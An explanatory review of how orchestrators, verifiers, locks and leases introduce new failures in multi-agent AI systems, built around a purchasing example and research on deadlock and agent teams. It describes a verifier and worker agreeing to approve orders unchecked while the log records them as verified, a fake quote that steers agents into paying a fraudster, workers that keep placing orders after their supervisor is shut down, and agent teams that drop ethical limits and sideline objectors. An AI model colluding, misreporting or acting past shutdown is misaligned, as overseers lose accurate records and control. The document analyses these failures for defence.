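# How governance and coordination layers create new failures in multi-agent AI systems

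## What governance layers do and when a failure counts as new

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web search or a payment system, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another, even if they don't exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent can change what another does or knows, such as a shared folder.

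Companies that deploy several agents often add a governance layer. This is any component, whether an agent, a fixed rule or ordinary software, that assigns, checks, arbitrates, sanctions or records what the agents do. Companies have good reason to add these layers, because agents that each behave well alone can still fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". But a layer can also fail, or make other parts of the system fail, in ways that would be impossible without it.

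### A purchasing workflow

Suppose a company wants agents to buy its office equipment. An employee asks for forty monitors at no more than €12,000 in total, with delivery before a new office opens on the first of the month. The company is the principal, the usual term for the party an agent acts for.

The simplest version has two workers. A sourcing worker looks for suppliers and collects quotes. An ordering worker chooses a quote, fills in the purchase order and sends it. This might well be enough for ordering monitors. But when requests pile up, each worker may assume that the other has confirmed the delivery date, and neither tracks the whole request.

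So the company adds an orchestrator, an agent that splits the request, delegates the parts and combines the results. This divides the work while keeping the full request in one place. The company then adds a verifier, which compares each draft order with the employee's original request and the company's purchasing rules. No order goes out unless the verifier accepts it. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of check, because otherwise each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody notices that the combined result is wrong.

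Last, a manager agent sets the other agents' spending limits and computing budgets, scores their work and decides which of them gets the next job. If the verifier rejects the same order three times, the manager makes the final decision, so it is also an arbiter. The manager adds consequences and a way to end disputes. All five agents log their messages and decisions so that an employee can later find out which agent did what.

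Most companies run simpler systems than this. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found few organisations that connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start parallel workers for sub-tasks.

### Taking the layer away

Many failures in this workflow can have causes other than its governance layer. A failure counts as introduced if it could not have occurred, or would have been rarer, without the layer. Removing the layer and rerunning the same tasks shows whether the failure disappears, becomes rarer or stays.

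Agents give different outputs on different runs, so one rerun is weak evidence. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate over many runs with the layer and $p_0$ the rate without it. If $p_0 = 0$, the failure depends entirely on the layer. If $p_0$ is above zero but below $p_1$, the layer introduced at least a share $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the failures. The true share is higher if the layer also prevented some failures that would have happened without it, because it must then have caused more new ones to reach $p_1$. If $p_0$ equals or exceeds $p_1$, the layer has not caused a net increase in failures.

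Suppose the sourcing worker misreads a quote and enters a price without tax. The verifier misses the mistake, and the order runs over budget. The same order would have gone out with the same mistake if there had been no verifier, so the verifier failed to prevent this failure but did not introduce it.

Now suppose the order is correct, but the supplier's legal name on the quote differs from the trading name in the company's records, and the verifier rejects the order as a mismatch. The quote expires and the office opens without monitors. The verifier introduced this failure, because the monitors would have arrived without it.

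Another failure can occur when the ordering worker and the verifier both fall behind schedule. The worker proposes that the verifier approve small orders unread, the verifier agrees, and the log fills with approvals of orders that were never checked. (Words like "propose" describe the agents' outputs here and don't imply intentions.) This failure is also introduced by the governance layer, because without a verifier there would be no check to skip. A wrong order approved unread would also have gone through with no verifier, so the additional harm comes from relying on the approvals. For example, an employee may stop looking at orders because the log lists them as verified, or a manager agent may raise spending limits because the record is clean.

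Whether a failure counts as new depends largely on how it is described. "The verifier rejected a correct order" describes a failure that is new by definition, because it cannot happen without a verifier. "The monitors did not arrive in time" can happen with or without one, so measuring the verifier's contribution requires comparing how often it happens in each system. Failures should therefore be counted by their outcome for the company.

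The agents' knowledge of the verifier also matters. If the ordering worker's instructions mention that a verifier will check its drafts, the worker may draft less carefully, and the verifier's presence would then have helped cause the missed tax error. A fair comparison removes the verifier and every mention of it.

### How a safeguard can cause an accident

The suspicion that safeguards cause accidents long predates AI agents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that typical precautions add complexity and so may help create new categories of accident. He placed systems on two scales, which he explains again in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Interactive complexity is how much parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. Its signs include feedback loops, indirect information and several controls that interact. Tight coupling is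 a lack of slack, which means that steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and only one method reaches the goal.

An assembly line is linear, so a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine, defeat the safeguards and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

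Perrow's model case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which over half of a reactor core melted. He traces it to four failures, each of which would have been easy to handle alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a clearer example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. This failure counts as new under the counterfactual test, because that blockage could not have happened without the zirconium.

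The purchasing workflow moves along both scales as the company adds layers. Two workers form one pair of agents that can affect each other, and five agents form ten pairs. Some of the new links form loops. The verifier's rejections lower the ordering worker's score, so the manager cuts that worker's computing budget. The worker then drafts worse orders, which the verifier rejects. Coupling also tightens, because an approval must now arrive before the quote expires.

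Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some complex and tightly coupled systems. Dulac and colleagues accept his point about redundancy but call his conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard or decouple the parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact and kept ample distance between aircraft. The equivalents for purchasing agents would be a spending cap inside the payment software, or an order form with fixed fields instead of free text. These are also governance layers, but they add few new interactions. The objection is especially strong for software, because a company can usually pause a purchase order, whereas reactor operators cannot pause a meltdown.

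A verifier is a form of redundancy because it checks work that another agent has already done. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, who had already studied how redundancy affects safety, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such efforts can backfire and increase the risks they target. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) explains Sagan's three mechanisms with examples.

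- Common-cause errors. Backups help only if they fail independently. The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, and one accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three. A verifier that runs on the same language model as the worker is in a similar position.
- Diffused responsibility. The more people check something, the less carefully each of them looks. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches that someone had installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. (That the crowd of reviewers was part of the cause is Norman's suspicion; he offers no proof.)
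- Greater risk-taking. Drivers with seat belts drive faster, and operators push a machine past its first limit because a second detector stands behind it.

Norman adds that when a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers bypass it, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. The verifier and worker who skip the check to catch up on their schedule do much the same.

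These points don't establish how strong the effects are, and the outcome depends on their strength. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal issue, critiques Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking. In that illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances are independent and only one needs to succeed, $n$ guards of effectiveness $e$ succeed with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. Under that formula, which fits the curves Bunn describes, the probability of success is 84% with two guards, 56% with five, and 0% with six.

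Bunn then changed one assumption and let each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The same formula now climbs to about 92% at five guards, then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of plausible size. The same mechanism can therefore be used to justify stopping at two guards or hiring a dozen, and there were no public data to determine which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

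Results about guards and pilots do not automatically transfer to language models. Experiments would have to show whether an agent's work becomes less careful when a checker reviews it. This is easier to test with agents than with guards, because a designer can run the same workflow a thousand times with three verifiers, with one and with none.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers in a market acting together to keep prices up.

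Governance layers can produce all three. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how a rule can produce miscoordination, though it was not designed to. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a very old model, on different driving conventions. One learned to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to yield to the left, as in India. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised models failed in 31 of 40. A rule of the road is a coordination layer, and it works only if everyone follows the same one. By the formula above, the two conventions together introduced at least 29 of the 31 failures, or 94%. Forty runs is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. The same thing happens in the purchasing workflow if the orchestrator tells the workers to compare prices before tax while the verifier's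 rules give the budget after tax. The verifier then rejects good orders even though every agent follows its instructions.

The manager's scoring can create conflict. Suppose the manager scores the verifier by errors found and the ordering worker by orders completed. The two agents used to share a goal, but now they have different ones. The verifier rejects anything borderline, the worker resubmits with cosmetic changes, the quote expires, and neither gets any credit.

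In collusion, a verifier cooperates with a worker instead of checking its output. The governance layer makes this cooperation a failure by assigning the verifier to check the worker, since a verifier is useful only if it judges the output independently. Hammond and colleagues list collusion among the problems for adversarial safety schemes, in which one AI system checks or opposes another.

The three categories do not cover every failure. A verifier that misreads a supplier's name isn't colluding with anyone, and its goals don't conflict with the worker's. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of incompetence separately, under risk factors. They also expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, better models will make fewer mistakes like the verifier's but may become better at colluding.

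### Where the evidence comes from

Controlled simulations come closest to the counterfactual test. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give agents roles such as planner, executor, verifier and moderator, and define failure in advance. They repeat each condition, and between conditions they change only some feature of the interaction, such as the incentives or who can talk to whom, while keeping prompts and roles the same. Leaving a layer out can also cause failures. In one of the 15 scenarios, agents with incompatible constraints failed to converge when a moderator only summarised the discussion and nobody had the power to decide. The main weakness of these simulations is that their tasks and stakes are artificial.

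Trace studies classify failures in the logs of completed runs. Reid and colleagues cite one that attributed roughly one in three failures to miscoordination between agents. Such a count shows where failures occur, but on its own it can't show which ones the layer introduced, because it includes no runs without the layer. Company reports also lack this comparison, and companies choose what to publish. The reports can still help explain causes. For example, GitHub's engineers blamed unreliable free-text handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

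Incidents have real stakes but usually nothing to compare them with. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes how investigators find conditions A and B at the site of an accident and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

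## Orchestrators that assign and combine work

An orchestrator interprets each request, splits it into parts, delegates each part to a worker, then collects and combines the results. The purchasing company added an orchestrator because its two workers kept losing track of the whole request. The orchestrator fixes that, but the workers now see only what it passes on, so its mistakes reach both of them.

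### What can go missing at each step

An orchestrator can turn its own guesses into requirements when it interprets a request. The employee asked for forty monitors but gave no screen size. A human buyer would probably ask which size. If the orchestrator picks 24 inches and writes that into the sub-task, the workers cannot tell whether the employee wanted that size or the orchestrator guessed it.

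When an orchestrator splits a task among workers, they can together exceed a limit that covers several parts of the task, even if each worker stays within it. Suppose a €12,000 budget has to cover both monitors and delivery. If one worker compares monitor prices and another books the shipping, each can stay under €12,000 while the total goes over.

When an orchestrator delegates work, it sends each worker a short message instead of the full request, and details get lost. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a request to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles of a software company. The user asked for a word game that picks a new five-letter word at random, without a fixed word bank, but the agents delivered a game with a fixed word list.

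Collecting results fails when a worker reports a result without the reason for it. In another example from the same paper, a supervisor agent told a phone-app agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had opened the app's documentation, which specified a phone number as the username. But it reported only that the login details were wrong, the supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing until the task failed.

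When the orchestrator combines the results, parts that look fine separately can produce a useless whole. ChatDev's agents once produced a chess program that compiled and passed their reviews, but nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. In a similar case from forecasting, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces one overconfident probability to a chain of agents in which the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

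If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each of the five steps, and the steps are independent, it has a $0.95^5$, or about 77%, chance of surviving the whole cycle. Attaching the original request to every message would help, but it takes computing time and shows every worker information that most of them don't need. Ordinary software that inspects each handoff would take less computing time. *Maat* (2026) proposes such checks, for example that all required fields are present and that names and numbers stay the same from one agent to the next. These would catch a changed delivery date but not the invented screen size, because every message after the first would contain the same size.

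### Which failures come from the coordination

To find out how common such failures are, Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus) on programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but they were measured on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems.

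Six experts first read about 150 traces and described whatever went wrong, without starting from a list of categories. Three annotators then refined the category definitions until their labels matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Compared with the human labels, o1 missed 23% of the failures, and about 17% of the failures it reported were false positives.

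The result was 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares below add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions and does not come from the study.

| Category | Failure mode | Share | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Yes |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | No |
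| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Yes |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | No |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
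| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Yes |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | Yes |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% | Yes |

Coordination plays a smaller role in these failures than the category names suggest. The most common failure mode in the inter-agent misalignment category is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen with a single agent. Only three modes, which together account for about 4% of the failures, clearly require several agents or a division of roles. Even those are new mainly in how they are described, since a lone agent might have failed the same tasks.

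The remaining 96% may still include many failures that the coordination made more common. For instance, an agent is more likely to repeat a step if nobody has told it that the step is finished. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a follow-up from October 2026, looks at agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. It treats step repetition, lost history and conversation resets as products of a shared process that don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. Separate contexts bring other problems, such as an agent never discovering what another could do for it. In both settings, agents delegate work and then fail to use the result. They may also distort the scope of a task when they pass it on, a problem that is worse when they serve different principals.

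Like other trace studies, this one lacks matched runs without the coordination. Cemri and colleagues came closer to a comparison in two experiments on ChatDev, where they changed the organisation but kept the same model. In some runs, the agent playing the product chief had ended conversations without the chief executive's agreement. Clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6%. So the way the agents were organised caused some failures. But the larger gain came from adding a layer, so the results are evidence only against bad layers.

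Failures also depend on the model. MetaGPT had 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its design was the same. All the models in the study are now old, but *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the 14 modes to somewhat newer ones, including GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The modes probably transfer better than the percentages, which vary even within the original study. In a subset of 210 traces, with 30 from each framework, inter-agent misalignment accounts for 36.9% of failures instead of 32.3%.

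Faults that developers report look more mundane. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 public code repositories. The most common root cause was mismatched data formats, at 28%, and another 22% came from changes in software the agents depended on. Some practitioners surveyed for the paper thought its list of faults needed more on multi-agent coordination. Bug reports probably undercount coordination failures, since a forgotten requirement doesn't produce an error message, as a format mismatch often does.

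### Why half a job description is worse than none

Three of the 15 scenarios that Huang and colleagues simulated concern how an orchestrator assigns work. In one, a front-end agent turns the user's request into instructions for the other agents. It concentrates on splitting up the task and overlooks ambiguities in the request, so the agents after it may carry out a misreading. The structure encourages this screen-size problem because the only agent in contact with the user has the job of producing instructions.

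Another experiment tests over-adherence to initial instructions, in which agents keep following an outdated or unsafe instruction after something unexpected happens, instead of asking for confirmation. Suppose the orchestrator tells the ordering worker to take the cheapest quote, and the cheapest supplier then announces a three-week delay. An over-adherent worker still orders from that supplier, and the monitors don't arrive before the office opens.

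The remaining experiment is about role allocation, where ambiguous instructions lead agents to duplicate each other's work. The agents did worst when the instructions were moderately ambiguous, not when they were vaguest. They followed very clear assignments, and when assignments were very vague, they worked out a division of labour themselves. With partial assignments they also tried to adapt, but their adaptations clashed with the roles they already had.

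A toy calculation shows how a partial assignment can lead to work being skipped or duplicated. Suppose the orchestrator assigns supplier research to one worker and ordering to the other, but forgets about confirming the delivery date. If each worker independently notices the gap and fills it with probability $p$, exactly one of them does so with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. The rest of the time, both call the supplier or neither does. With five workers, the chance that exactly one fills the gap is at most 41%. Workers with no assigned roles have to discuss who does what before starting, so they are more likely to spot the gap.

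An orchestrator could avoid this by specifying everything, but it would have to foresee every question a worker might have. It could also let workers stop and ask. Huang and colleagues recommend explicit mechanisms for pausing, clarifying, settling disputes and replanning. But each question takes time, and a worker waiting for an answer may delay others that need its result.

### Requests with borrowed permissions

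An orchestrator passes on authority as well as information. This can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions to carry out a request that the requester had no permission to make. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, with a story about a compiler at a commercial computing service. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

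In the purchasing workflow, the sourcing worker can read emails but can't make payments. The ordering worker can make payments and edit suppliers' bank details. An attack could go like this:

1. A fraudster sends a fake quote with a note that the supplier has changed banks.
2. The sourcing worker includes the new account number in its results.
3. The orchestrator turns the results into a sub-task, "update the account and place the order", and sends it to the ordering worker.
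4. The ordering worker confirms that the message comes from the orchestrator and that it has permission to edit bank details. Both are true, so it makes the change and pays the fraudster.

Nobody checked whether the party that started the chain was allowed to change the account. The company had separated reading emails from making payments to prevent this, but the orchestrator reconnected them. A single agent that did both jobs could fail the same way, so the failure is new only in comparison with two workers that can't send each other instructions. The list of permissions also makes the failure harder to notice, because it still shows that the sourcing worker can't make payments.

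One remedy is to attach the identity of every agent in the chain to the request and allow only actions that every agent has permission to take. This blocks the fraud, but also every honest purchase that starts with a quote, because the sourcing worker doesn't have permission to make payments.

A more practical remedy is to issue a permission for each request. The employee's request would come with a token that allows up to €12,000 in payments to bank accounts already on file. The ordering worker would have to use this token instead of its general permissions, so the attempt to change the account would fail. The check belongs in the harness, Reid and colleagues' term for the software that turns a model's outputs into actions, because ordinary software applies a rule however persuasive a message is. The drawback is that someone has to predict what each request will need. A token that is too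 narrow blocks a genuine new supplier until an employee steps in, while one that is too broad lets much of the fraud through again.

### Workers that outlive their supervisor

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. Suppose the employee sees that the orchestrator has chosen the wrong monitors and shuts it down. The orchestrator's loop ends, but the ordering worker runs its own loop, perhaps on another machine, and already has its instructions and its token. It places the order and sends a confirmation to an orchestrator that is no longer running, while the employee believes everything has stopped. Without the orchestrator, the employee would have been using the ordering worker directly and would have stopped it.

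Programmers have long dealt with orphaned processes, and one remedy is a lease, which lets a worker act only for a fixed time $L$, say one minute, unless its supervisor renews it. If the supervisor stops, the worker stops when its lease expires. But a network outage longer than $L$ also stops healthy workers, because the renewals can't reach them. Increasing $L$ lets workers survive longer outages but gives orphans more time to do damage.

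Leases can also add up when workers start workers of their own. Suppose the orchestrator renews a worker's lease and stops a moment later. Just before that lease runs out, the worker renews its own sub-worker's lease for another full term $L$, and so on down the chain. With $d$ levels below the orchestrator, the last agent can run for almost $dL$ after the shutdown. Letting no lease outlast the lease of the agent that granted it brings the limit back to $L$.

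The company could instead cancel all the tokens for a request in the payment software. This works even if nobody knows which agents are still running, but it may interrupt a job after the order has gone out and before the delivery is booked, and someone then has to fix the unfinished job. A better language model would help little, because an orphaned worker may be doing what its supervisor told it to do.

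### Agent teams that drop ethical limits

A team of agents that can lose a delivery date can lose an ethical limit in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested for this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They compared teams with single agents running on the same model, on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicts with ethics.

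In ten of the tasks, agents with different roles in a consultancy exchange emails and write a proposal for a client. The researchers based each scenario on an American enforcement action, such as a settlement over discriminatory lending. Language models scored the proposals for business value and adherence to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the other two tasks, a project manager agent splits a programming job among coding agents. One job is to recommend news articles when the fake ones attract more views, and the other is to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

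With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent. In the lending task, which shows the contrast best, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

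Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, since the business rubric marks proposals down for switching to a more ethical problem than the client's. The evidence for the ethics gap is stronger. On the 7-point ethics scale, single agents led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated the single agents higher, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one crowdworker rated each of the 74 proposals, but a gap that size is unlikely to be noise.

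Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to divided responsibility. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, focused on them and didn't raise ethical concerns, while single agents had the whole problem in view. In one run of the news task, the request set a limit of 5% misinformation. The team's documentation relaxed the limit to 20%, and its ranking code then put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. The result was 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The researchers say that different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and that neither saw the other's work.

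This looks like an ordinary handoff error. A formula that puts likely misinformation first would make sense in a queue for human moderators, so the coding agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. The coding agents also shared one codebase, so either could have opened the other's file. Divided work is a better explanation for why nobody caught the mistake than for why it was made.

In the transcripts, when some agents in the consultancy objected, others ignored their emails and then left the objectors out of later ones, so the final proposal came from the agents that were willing to continue. This exclusion of dissenters is a separate mechanism that could operate even if every agent had read the whole request.

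Role-play alone doesn't produce the gap, since the single agents in the consultancy tasks also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. The gap also doesn't depend much on having an orchestrator. Across 90 randomly sampled consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, it made little difference whether the team was flat or hierarchical. This fits the divided-responsibility explanation, since a flat team divides its work too.

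With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy task and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. The teams in the first two tasks still divided the work, so dividing work isn't enough to cause the gap. Better training of the individual agents closes the gap only some of the time. GPT-4.1 showed no gap on the same ethics rubric, but its single agents already scored low, so a team's score had little room to fall.

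The teams' wider range of approaches could also explain the result. A wider search will turn up more solutions that are profitable and unethical, even if every agent acts as if it were fully responsible. The single coding agents got extra iterations, which partly addresses this, but a stricter comparison would run several single agents and keep the most profitable result.

Divided responsibility therefore remains a plausible partial cause, supported by transcripts but not by an experiment that varies it. A simple experiment could test the same team under two conditions, one that copies the ethical limits into every sub-task and another that makes one agent responsible for the whole result, with the power to block it. If the gap closes in either condition without a matching drop in the number of approaches the team tries, divided responsibility caused much of the gap.

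## Locks, approvals and tie-breaking that leave agents stuck

Agents can depend on the same files and systems even when an orchestrator has divided the job neatly between them. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a case on a live server cluster. One agent repaired three services that were running faulty software versions. A second agent made a test copy of one of those services, but looked up its version just before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version. Giving each agent its own objects to edit would not have helped, because they never changed the same object.

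Coordination layers prevent such errors by making agents wait. A lock gives one agent sole use of a file until it finishes, and an approval rule holds back a change until another agent has checked it. But agents that wait for each other can get stuck.

### Two workers that wait for each other

Suppose the sourcing worker locks the supplier list to enter a new monitor price, while the ordering worker locks the budget sheet to enter the order. Under the company's rules, each worker must keep its lock until the other approves its change, and may check changes only against finished files. The ordering worker can't check the new price against the budget sheet because its own entry there is unfinished, and the sourcing worker can't check the order against the supplier list because its new price there is unfinished. Each needs the other's approval before it can give its own, so neither ever finishes.

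This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. In 1971, Edward Coffman and two colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. Removing any one of them prevents deadlock but has drawbacks.

| Condition | In the example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use a resource at a time | Only one worker can edit each file | Workers edit private copies, check against the last saved versions and merge later | The order may go out at the old price |
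| Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while waiting for more | Each worker keeps its lock while it waits for approval | A worker withdraws its draft and releases its lock whenever it has to wait | The worker has to redo its entry |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent | Nobody can take a worker's lock | A manager or a timeout takes one of the locks | The worker may leave a half-finished change behind |
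| Circular wait: the agents wait for each other in a closed loop | Each worker waits for the other | Nobody may open the budget sheet while a price change is pending | The ordering worker sits idle, and someone has to rank every shared resource in advance |

### Five philosophers and five forks

The textbook version of this problem goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they all wait forever for the one on their right.

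*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) filled every seat with a copy of the same language model. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. An agent with both forks ate and put them back automatically. The table shows how often groups of five agents without communication deadlocked, over 20 or 30 runs per condition.

| Model | All acting at once | Acting in turn |
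|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked at least as often as agents choosing at random. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, which causes the deadlock, while random agents rarely all do the same thing. When the agents acted in turn, three of the five models avoided deadlock, as did the random agents.

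The benchmark's definition of deadlock is broader than Coffman's. It includes any moment when every fork is in use and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. It also includes runs that reach 30 steps before every agent has eaten enough, which explains the high rate for Claude Opus 4.5 when its agents act in turn. Those agents chose to wait in about 36% of their actions, and in the stalled runs none of them held two forks or put one down.

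Letting the agents send one round of messages before acting barely helped. Gemini's rate fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, though neither change is statistically clear. If all five agents announce that they will take the left fork, each learns there is a problem but not which of them should change its plan. If they all switch to the right fork, they are stuck again. There may also be a simpler reason. The published prompts suggest that agents in the one-round condition wrote their message and chose their action in the same reply, so a message could affect only the next step.

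Extra rounds of messages let Gemini's agents see each other's plans and revise their own before acting. With three rounds, they had no deadlocks in 20 runs, and with five rounds they had one. Three rounds required four to five times as many model calls, and the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Showing agents what had happened in earlier steps, without adding rounds, made no clear difference.

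A fixed rule worked as well and took only one extra paragraph in the prompt. Even-numbered agents were told to take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents to take the left fork first, and all agents to wait if their first fork was in use. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that doesn't get it waits without holding a fork, which leaves its other fork free. This makes a circular wait impossible, so the absence of deadlocks in 20 runs mainly shows that the model can follow a rule. The rule also produced the most meals of any five-agent condition, about 0.73 per step compared with 0.15 under the default prompt, but some agents ate much more than others. Telling agents to hesitate occasionally also prevented deadlock, but they ate only 0.28 meals per step.

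Doubling the group to ten agents cut Gemini's deadlock rate to 10%, but a larger group probably wouldn't reduce deadlocks over a company's files. At a round table, a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. When agents share files, any two can block each other, so a larger group creates more chances for a deadlock.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari show that a good rule can make a weak model reliable at this task. They go too far in concluding that deadlock depends on the protocol rather than the model's capability, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 65 percentage points under the same protocol. They also tested the successful message rounds and prompts only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

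### A perfect score for doing nothing

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) followed this up with 630 runs, most of them on newer models. The agents always acted in turn, in a shuffled order, for five rounds. With five agents, GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 in 10% each. The rules differ from those of the first benchmark, so these figures aren't evidence that newer models are worse. Acting in turn doesn't prevent deadlock by itself, because agents can still take their left forks one after another.

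The follow-up also gave each run a single score:

$$r = d + 0.5\,t - 0.3\,v - 0.1\,w$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the run ended without a deadlock and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the average number of meals per agent per round, $v$ is the variance in meals between agents, and $w$ is the share of actions spent waiting.

With five agents, Mistral-Small 24B scored 0.827 on average, although none of its agents ate. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose agents did eat, scored 0.454 and 0.676. Mistral's agents avoided deadlock in 83% of runs, and they avoided the inequality penalty because they all ate nothing. Under this formula, the first meal lowers the score. With five agents and five rounds, it adds 0.02 for productivity and subtracts about 0.05 for inequality. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 because the software couldn't parse its tool calls, so its agents never did anything.

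A company could make the same mistake by monitoring its purchasing agents only for stalled orders, because agents that never order anything would look perfect. The company can avoid this by counting deliveries.

### Locks that last for minutes

Databases usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may read a file, reason for several minutes and only then write its change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* that this delay causes many failures that look like poor communication. Other agents can change the file during the delay. Locking the file prevents this but makes them wait several minutes.

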